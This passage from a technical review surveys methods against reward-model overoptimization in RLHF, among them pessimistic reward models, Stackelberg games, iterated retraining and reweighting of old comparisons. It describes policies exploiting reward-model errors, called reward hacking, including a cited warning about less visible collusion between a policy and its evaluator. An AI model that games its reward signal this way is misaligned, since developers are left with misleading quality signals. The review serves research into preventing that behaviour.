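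A reward model now counts as consistent with the data if its log-likelihood is within ζ = 2 of the best achievable. With only three comparisons, consistent models range from putting C 3.85 points ahead of A to putting it 1.70 points behind. If the baseline always writes A, the least favorable model is the one that puts C 1.70 points behind, and a policy trained against it almost never writes C. This removes the inflated score without any new comparisons. If C had instead won 200 of 300 comparisons, the range would be 0.45 to 0.94 points ahead, and C would keep most of its score.

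Choosing a pessimistic reward model targets overoptimization more directly than PARL's objective, which rewards predictable labels. The distribution mismatch remains because the reward model still learns from the existing comparisons, but training pushes the policy less toward answers whose rewards the mismatch makes unreliable.

A pessimistic reward model favors whatever the baseline does, so the baseline needs to be good. If the baseline always wrote C, the least favorable reward model would put C 3.85 points ahead, and the policy would write C almost every time.

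In this game the policy leads and the reward model follows, as in foresighted policy optimization, but here one player maximizes the same objective that the other minimizes. The policy's gradient can therefore be computed with the reward model held fixed, because the reward model's adjustment doesn't change the objective to first order. This removes the need for a steering term or an inverse Hessian. Under some conditions the order of play also doesn't matter, unlike in the café example.

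### From a worst case to an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use that freedom to turn the game into an ordinary training loss. They replace the hard limit on the reward model with a trade-off:

choose π to maximize min over r of { η E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] − ηβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + loss(r) },

where y comes from π, y′ from the baseline, and loss(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on a fixed dataset. The minimization may lower the policy's score, but it pays for any loss of fit. A larger η means more pessimism.

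The reduction takes three steps:

1. Swap the two players, so that the policy responds to the reward model.
2. Insert the policy's best response, which is the closed-form solution. Its score minus its KL penalty equals β log Z(x), so the problem becomes: choose r to minimize η E[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y′) ] + loss(r).
3. Express the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. The log Z terms cancel.

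Apart from a constant, this leaves

minimize ηβ E_base[ −log π(y′|x) ] + DPO loss(π).

The first term is an imitation loss, the kind used to train a model to copy demonstrations. The adversarial reward model's only remaining effect is this term, which pushes the policy to keep writing the baseline's responses. Because probabilities add up to one, this leaves less probability for responses that no comparison covers. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

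Their illustration has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which the reference policy writes 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The dataset is a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses. It is lowest when the second has probability zero, regardless of how often the policy writes the third. A policy that splits its output evenly between the best response and the worst therefore minimizes the loss, even though its mean true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. With the first response as the baseline, the imitation term makes the policy write that response every time.

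AIHF solves the same problem as step 2, with demonstrations as the baseline and w = ηβ. Li and colleagues derived it without considering a worst case, by looking for a reward such that a policy trained on it would produce the demonstrations. Similarly, the penalty γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) that Wu and colleagues added to SAIL is, up to a constant, an imitation loss with the reference policy as the baseline. So some of the gains from these two methods may come from pessimism.

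### What the data must cover

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any competitor policy π. It depends on a coverage coefficient C(π), which is the largest value, over all reward models r under consideration, of

(how much r understates the average gap between π and the baseline) / (r's root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs).

If C(π) is finite, a reward model that is accurate on the data can't be badly wrong about π in that direction. Suppose π always writes one response, the baseline always writes another, and that pair makes up 1% of the dataset. An error of e on the pair makes the root-mean-square error at least 0.1e, so C(π) is at most 10. If the pair never appears in the dataset, C(π) can be infinite.

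Liu and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π's by at most an amount proportional to (C(π)² + 1)/√N, plus KL(π ‖ π_ref)/√N. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. This is a guarantee against overoptimization because the dataset only has to cover one good policy, not all the bad responses that an optimizer might find.

The constants are less encouraging, because the first part of the bound includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible scores. That factor is about 445 for a range of 3 points and nearly half a billion for a range of 10. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the reward models under consideration. The swap in step 1 requires the set of reward models to have a convexity property, which linear models have but a neural network of fixed size generally lacks. The theorem therefore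 motivates using RPO on a language model, but its guarantee does not strictly apply there.

### RPO against DPO

The experiments used two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One was based on Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, and the other was based on Gemma and trained on a smaller mix of preference data. The preferred responses in each dataset served as the baseline. AlpacaEval 2.0, used here with a correction for length, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own.

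| Model and test | Before preference training | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO did better in every comparison, mostly by a small margin. In head-to-head comparisons on held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4, its win rate over DPO was 56% for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. Each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither is clearly different from 50%.

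Liu and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses as a sign of overoptimization. This log-probability fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO. But RPO's extra term maximizes it directly, so the result was nearly guaranteed and is weak evidence about true quality.

### Pessimism with fresh comparisons

RPO works from a fixed dataset. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, combines pessimism with new data. Each episode of the method (PbPO) has two steps:

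1. Train an "enhancer" policy to write responses that differ from the latest policy's in ways the existing comparisons don't cover. Label pairs with one response from each of the two policies, and add them to the dataset.
2. Form a confidence set of all reward models whose log-likelihood on the data so far is within ζ of the best. Choose the policy that most improves on the previous episode's policy under the least favorable reward model in the set.

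The previous policy is thus the baseline, and a change counts as an improvement only if it scores higher than that baseline under every plausible reward model. Jia proves that the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes grows roughly as d√K, where d is the number of features the reward model uses, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as K increases. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features and an exact solution to step 2.

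The version that runs on language models replaces the hard confidence set with a weighted likelihood term in the reward model's objective, and the exact solution with alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward model. The policy's objective, as printed, omits the likelihood term. The policy and the reward model therefore no longer share an objective, and the exact gradient would include a steering term that the algorithm leaves out. Leaving out the steering term may be harmless, because the updates still follow the gradient of the shared objective that Liu and colleagues use.

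In the experiments, GPT-4 labeled 32 pairs in each of up to 300 episodes. The table gives the average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. Online PPO is a form of iterated RLHF that retrains the reward model on new pairs in every episode.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| PPO, fixed comparisons | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO, 300 episodes | 49.9 | 67.6 |
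| Online DPO, 300 episodes | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| PbPO, 100 episodes | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| PbPO, 300 episodes | 57.1 | 71.8 |

PbPO outperformed both online baselines after a third as many episodes. A version that scores each token did slightly better still, with 57.6 and 72.4. However, the online baselines did barely better than training with fixed comparisons, so they may not have been well tuned.

An ablation on LLaMA2-7B is more informative. In each episode, it first fits the reward model to the new comparisons and then optimizes the policy, which amounts to iterated RLHF with PbPO's data collection. It did significantly worse than the full method on all four tests shown. This is fairly direct evidence that choosing the reward model against the policy helps, even when fresh data are available. But the outcome measured is benchmark accuracy, and Jia doesn't report whether the learned reward diverged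 from true quality.

### When the labels themselves are biased

More comparisons won't correct a consistent bias among annotators, such as a preference for longer answers. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* applies pessimism to this problem within SAIL, where the policy trains on comparisons of its own responses. The true probability that people prefer one response may differ from the observed one by up to ρ on every pair, and the policy minimizes its loss under the worst errors within that limit.

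The worst case has a simple formula. With m for the implicit reward margin, the loss is −log σ(m) if the first response wins and −log σ(−m) if it loses, and these differ by exactly |m|. Shifting the probability of the label by ρ in the harmful direction therefore adds ρ|m|, so

robust loss = SAIL loss + ρ E[ |m| ], with pairs from the policy.

At m = 3, an error of 0.1 in the label's probability adds 0.3 to the loss. If the pairs stayed fixed, a radius of ρ = 0.075 would make the policy treat an 88% preference as 81%, and any preference between 42.5% and 57.5% as a tie.

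But the pairs change with the policy, so a policy can reduce the penalty either by staying near the reference or by collapsing to a single response. Two identical responses have m = 0, so a policy that always writes the same thing incurs no penalty. In a two-response example from the paper's appendix, the penalty grows as the policy moves away from an even split, then shrinks as the policy approaches certainty.

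The policy was a simple distribution over 12 candidate responses per prompt, with seven adjustable parameters, and no language model was trained. The experiment used training labels biased toward a redundancy-like trait wherever it conflicted with the true reward. The results below are averages over 10 seeds, with label errors of up to 0.075. The last row is SAIL with an ordinary, tuned KL penalty.

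| Method | Loss on true preferences | Worst-case loss | Mean size of the log-ratio gap, m/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| SAIL with a KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust policy's worst-case loss is lower, as intended. However, 0.6931 is log 2, the loss from assigning 50% probability to each answer in every comparison. Together with the tiny log-ratio gap, this suggests that the robust policy hardly moved from the reference and resists biased labels because it learned almost nothing from them. Plain SAIL had the lower loss until the evaluation labels moved about 23% of the way from the true preferences to the worst case. The KL penalty did nearly as well as the robust method, so in this test the worst-case analysis added little beyond the benefit of staying close to the reference.

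### How much caution is too much?

Pessimism treats an untested response the same way whether it is good or bad. In Liu and colleagues' example, the third response had a true reward of 0. If its true reward had been 2, the dataset would have been the same, and RPO would have trained the policy away from the best response available.

How often this happens depends on the size of the uncertainty set. If people in the example of A and C actually prefer C two-thirds of the time, then with ζ = 2, C needs 36 comparisons at that win rate before even the least favorable reward model scores it above A. With ζ = 10, it needs 177. A cautious policy that avoids C won't produce those comparisons, so PbPO needs its enhancer to collect them.

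Theory is little practical help in choosing the size of the set. PbPO's proof requires a ζ proportional to d times a logarithm. The reward model for LLaMA2-7B is a linear layer on 4,096 features, so ζ would be in the tens of thousands even with a constant of 1. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69 per comparison, or about 6,700 over all 9,600 comparisons in the experiment. The set would therefore include this model, no change of policy could count as a sure improvement, and the policy would not change. Jia instead tuned the weight on the likelihood term, trying values from 0 to 0.1. The reward model failed to learn at a weight of 0, and the two highest weights did about equally well. A higher weight means less pessimism, so the best results came from the least pessimistic settings tried.

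The same tension appears in the other two methods. In RPO's theorem, η shrinks as data accumulate, but the experiments fixed it at 0.005 because that value performed well in evaluation. If η doesn't shrink, the pull toward the baseline remains even with unlimited data. In the oracle-robust experiment, validation on worst-case loss selected a radius equal to the full label error, which nobody would know in practice. Another rule, which allowed the policy's true reward to fall by no more than 0.001, selected a radius one-fortieth as large. The paper calls the choice a matter of risk tolerance.

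### Other games called Stackelberg

Three further methods use a leader and a follower but don't ask how a reward model and a policy should respond to each other.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* there is no reward model that scores single responses. The leader policy maximizes the chance that people prefer its response to the follower policy's revision:

choose π to maximize min over ω of E[ P(y beats y′) ], where y comes from π(·|x) and y′ from ω(·|x, y),

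with a KL penalty for each player. This can handle preferences that run in a circle, which no single score can represent. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The follower answers each response with the one that beats it, so three turns cover all three, and every user sees their favorite. Three independent random draws would include a given user's favorite only 70% of the time.

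With a half-billion-parameter model, the follower's revisions beat the leader's drafts in 60.5% of comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% before training to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. However, the follower's accuracy on checkable instructions fell from 67.5% to 61.9%. The pairwise preference model can still be wrong, and these results don't show how far the policies exploited its errors.

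Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization, by Chu and colleagues, appears to be an earlier title for Stackelberg Self-Annotation. It resembles the pessimistic methods because it uses worst-case preferences, but its adversary changes the assumed human preferences, and no reward model is trained with the policy's response in view.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the game to look for errors. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much the models disagreed about a pair of responses. The leader writes a response that should cause little disagreement, and the follower writes an alternative that should cause as much as possible. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, since the models' average prediction matched a language model acting as the true judge on 92.0% of the pairs with the least disagreement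 and on 59.4% of those with the most.

Formenti and colleagues set a disagreement threshold that 10% of pairs from the untrained policies exceeded. After training, 33.7% of pairs exceeded it, and the share of all generated pairs that both exceeded it and were real errors rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But only 29.7% of the trained policies' high-disagreement pairs were errors, compared with roughly 44% implied by the figures for the untrained policies, so each label found fewer errors. Labels usually cost far more than generated text, so it may be cheaper to sample many pairs from the untrained policies and label those on which the models disagree. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether correcting the errors found through training makes the preference models harder to exploit.

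## How far does retraining on fresh data go without a bilevel term?

Pessimistic methods make the policy avoid responses that the reward model may have scored wrongly, while iterated RLHF corrects the reward model's errors with new comparisons. Iterated RLHF needs no hypergradient, and many developers already know how to run it, so a bilevel method has to outperform it to justify the extra work.

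### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues measured how overoptimization changes over repeated rounds of retraining. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, trained on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

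The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | everything pooled |
| Reward | latest reward model, average or lowest score across all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | supervised model, latest policy, or a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | supervised model |

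In the first round, which is the sequential pipeline, gold reward fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward at those distances, whichever comparisons the reward model used. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed over the rounds, but the gains flattened after about three rounds. Slight overoptimization remained in every configuration.

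Some of the advantage of pooling comes from quantity, since the reward model has 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But the reward models that used only the latest round, or a fixed-size sample, also avoided the collapse with just 1,000. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when their number stays the same. The latest-round version also did best in its final round, so it didn't show the harmful alternation from the earlier three-response example. The study didn't test a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's outputs, so we can't tell how much better it is to spread a fixed labeling budget over four rounds than to spend it all at the start.

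Restarting the policy was important. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the policy had lost much of its randomness, so it rarely sampled the responses that a better reward model would have scored higher. Blending worked better on average, but the worst seeds still didn't recover.

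Combining reward models had little effect at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking their average or lowest score had nearly caught up with pooling by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score is a simple form of pessimism, so pessimism and fresh data can work together.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of learned and gold scores after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL, even where the average scores looked close. This check can miss problems because rescaling removes differences in the size of the scores, which also affect the policy.

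In practice, laboratories train in repeated rounds. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic restarted from the supervised model each round in its 2022 work on a chat assistant. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds of selecting good samples, supervised training and DPO.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, but old comparisons can stand in for them if training gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by an importance weight,

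w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x) ].

The weight w is the current policy's probability of writing both responses, divided by the reference policy's. The probability of the labeler's choice cancels from this ratio because people would judge the same pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. With enough data, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on fresh ones. Training treats w as a constant, so the gradient of the weighted loss reproduces the fitting term of PARL's hypergradient but omits the policy-response term.

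In the three-response example at β = 0.5, a pair of A and C gets a weight of 44, while a pair of As gets 0.8. Weighting therefore gives much more influence to the old comparisons that expose the reward model's error. But it can't add information about C if the dataset has none, and a few very large weights can make the result depend on a handful of labels. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

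Their algorithm trains a policy with PPO, refits the reward model with the new weights, and continues from the latest policy for up to three stages. It also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to that policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 pairs and later judged the trained policies' responses against those in the datasets:

| Task and policy | Standard training | Three stages with refitted reward models |
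|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from one each. The method also beat PPO on gold reward at equal KL, even after the researchers tuned PPO's penalty. Refitting added little time, as the full run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO alone. Two further stages added only about 3 points to the win rate.

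It is much less clear that importance weighting caused these gains. Raw weights vary too much for language models, so Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and raised them to the power of 0.001. No pair could then gain more than about 0.2% in weight, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times rarer still kept about 90% of its weight. In a single-seed test, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7%. Refitting the reward model with equal weights might explain some of the rest, but the experiments didn't test this.

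The better evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used the raw weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. PPO's true reward rose and then fell, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum. A model that small can't be accurate everywhere, so it benefits from concentrating on the region the policy currently uses.

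Ackermann and colleagues got good results by continuing from the latest policy, which failed for Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is that Ackermann's policies were in better condition at the end of each stage. Their reward models had far more data, and their KL penalty was much stronger (a coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.0001). Ackermann and colleagues also found that refitting the reward model more often gave worse results, perhaps because PPO has to relearn its estimate of future reward each time the reward model changes.

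### Choosing the old comparisons closest to the policy

Selection is a cruder form of weighting. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) pause the policy's training, have it answer the prompts in an old preference dataset, and keep the comparisons in which at least one response resembles the policy's own answer. A separate network turns each response into a vector, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They then train the reward model on the selected comparisons before resuming the policy's training.

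The test used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, and chose 2,000 comparisons out of 75,000 in each of two rounds. Four selection rules favored similarity to the preferred response, the rejected response or both in different ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the trained policies against ordinary PPO:

| Opponent's reward model | Win rates after round one | Win rates after round two |
|---|---|---|
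| Trained on 2,000 random comparisons | 50–56% | 53–59% |
| Trained on all 75,000 | 36–40% | 41–55% |

The first round gives the fairest estimate of what selection adds because both sides had 2,000 comparisons. The advantage in that round was between 0 and 6 points. By the second round, the selected reward model had trained on two sets of 2,000, and two of the four rules beat the opponent trained on 75,000 comparisons in a small fraction of the training time. But Krishna and Sahoo didn't use a gold reward or track KL, so their results don't show whether selection reduces overoptimization. Also, the network they used measures similarity of style, and a response can match the policy's style without making any of the same mistakes.

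### What weighting does to a reward model's learning

Weighting can also change which features a reward model learns. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze a case simple enough for exact theory. The input x is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on only one weighted combination of them:

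r(x) = s(θ · x), where θ is an unknown direction and s is an unknown curve.

A two-layer network must first find θ and then fit s. It is trained on noisy numerical rewards y instead of comparisons, with each example weighted by exp(y/β). This is importance weighting toward the best policy, by the closed-form solution.

The weighting can reveal a direction that ordinary fitting finds only slowly. Some curves are almost uncorrelated with θ · x, but their squares or higher powers are correlated with it, and an exponential contains all of those powers. If β is very large, the weights are nearly equal and this extra signal becomes weak. If β is too small, a few high-reward examples dominate before the network has found θ. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any β above a threshold that doesn't increase with d lets a constant fraction of the network's units find the direction.

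Once the network has found θ, a smaller β can give a policy that earns more reward, but it also magnifies errors in fitting s. The bound is worse when the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the observed rewards, because those weights may concentrate on a narrow region where the model's reward estimates are too high.

Reweighting existing ratings sharply reduces the effective sample size as β falls, according to a calculation made for this report. Suppose people have rated 1,000 responses from the reference policy in the three-response example, and about 10 of them are C. Weighting by the faulty reward model's scores leaves an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², of 511 at β = 1, 41 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.25. The weighting correctly emphasizes C, but at low β the refitted model depends almost entirely on the 10 or so ratings of C. New comparisons of the policy's outputs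 would avoid this.

The theory therefore supports training on broad data first and shifting gradually toward the current policy. The work includes no test of that schedule on language models, and the theory assumes that the features stay fixed after the first stage.

### Updating the reward model during policy training

Several recent systems update the reward model throughout policy training instead of after each round. The clearest result comes from mathematics, where a program can supply reliable labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that takes the correct answer as input alongside the policy's solution. At each step, the method picks a solution that an automatic checker has marked correct, a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model trains on the pair. The checker misses 37% of correct solutions in a benchmark, but 96% of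 the solutions it accepts are correct, so it is a good source of positive examples.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Automatic checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 as test accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy kept rising. Yet the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark rose only from 89.4% when frozen to about 89.7% during the updates. The benefit must have come mostly from solutions that the benchmark didn't represent, which fits the earlier point that held-out accuracy is a poor test of a reward model.

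Cooper shows that ordinary updates can prevent severe overoptimization without a bilevel term. But each update used a known correct answer, which an open-ended assistant doesn't have. The system also scored only half a point higher than one using the checker alone.

Other systems try to do without outside labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. After each policy update, they train a small part of the reward model to widen the gap between the responses it already scores highest and lowest. They report that this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%.

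*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which also generates its own labels. The reward model learns to predict the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Training then raises the scores of responses clearly above that average and lowers those clearly below it, ignoring the uncertain cases. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. With the policy frozen, it reached 76.5%, so the changing policy contributed about 0.8 points. Further training on old preference data instead gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as Huang and colleagues do, gave 76.1%.

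The policy results favor restarting, as in the study by Wolf and colleagues. A new policy trained on the finished reward model won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the changing reward model and 51.7% for a policy trained with a fixed reward model. The method from Huang and colleagues won 52.0% in the same tests.

SAVE's theory describes a game in which the policy is optimized to find responses that the reward model handles badly, and the reward model is optimized to do well on them. But its algorithm holds the policy fixed during each reward update, so it has no policy-response term. Its labels, like SAIL's self-generated ones, add no information about what people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that outside human preferences remain necessary and warns that a policy and its evaluator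 can settle into a less visible form of reward hacking.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) changes the reward without retraining the reward model. A separate language model looks for signs of reward hacking in the policy's recent outputs and writes descriptions of what to penalize. A judge then checks new outputs against those descriptions. This brings in outside judgment, but only for the patterns that the language model detects.

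### An experiment that would isolate the bilevel term

Importance weights suggest a simple way to test PARL's extra term. On fresh pairs from the current policy, every weight w equals 1, so multiplying the loss by w changes nothing if training treats it as a constant. But if training differentiates through w, the policy-response term appears. With a KL penalty and a policy at its optimum, the gradient of each weight is

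∇w = (1/β) · ( ∇r(x, y_w) + ∇r(x, y_l) − 2 E[ ∇r(x, y′) ] ),

where y′ comes from the same policy. The two versions of the experiment can therefore share all their code except for one switch. A third version should use random noise in place of the term, as in the test suggested for SoBiRL.

The basic loop should be the strongest one that Wolf and colleagues found, which pools comparisons and restarts the policy from the supervised model. All versions should get the same number of new labels per round, but they can't use identical pairs throughout because their policies will differ after the first update. A shorter test can avoid this problem by starting from one saved policy and one set of labeled pairs, updating the reward model with and without the bilevel term, and training a policy against each resulting reward model. This measures the effect of a single update, and the full test shows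 whether the benefits or errors accumulate.

The bilevel term needs extra computation, so the version without it should get an equal amount, perhaps for a larger reward model or more policy training. The main result should be a curve of gold reward against KL from the original supervised model, since a single win rate could improve just because the reward is flatter. The researchers should also check each reward model's accuracy on new pairs from its own trained policy, which measures distribution mismatch more directly. A second gold model that supplied none of the labels would help detect policies that exploit the first.

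Detecting small differences will require many runs. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, roughly as in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, each version needs about 11 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

Published studies meet parts of this design:

| Study | Fresh comparisons on both sides | Difference between the two sides | Outcome |
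|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, SAIL on GPT-2 | apparently | extra gradient term | learning curves |
| Yang and colleagues, SoBiRL | yes | policy-response term, but also a different algorithm | true return on games and robots |
| Gauthier and colleagues, lookahead version | yes | approximate steering correction | win rate on TruthfulQA |
| Li and colleagues, AIHF | no, frozen baseline | reward updates and demonstrations | gold reward against KL |
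| Wolf and colleagues | yes, after round one | no bilevel version | gold reward against KL |

Agrawal's experiment comes closest to the missing test for a reward model that anticipates its policy, although SAIL has no separate reward model. The lookahead version of foresighted policy optimization comes closest for a policy that anticipates retraining. Wolf and colleagues' setup would suit the missing test. Each of their four-round runs took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, plus 18 hours for gold scoring, so three versions with 11 seeds each would need roughly 1,750 processor-hours, not counting the computation for the extra term.
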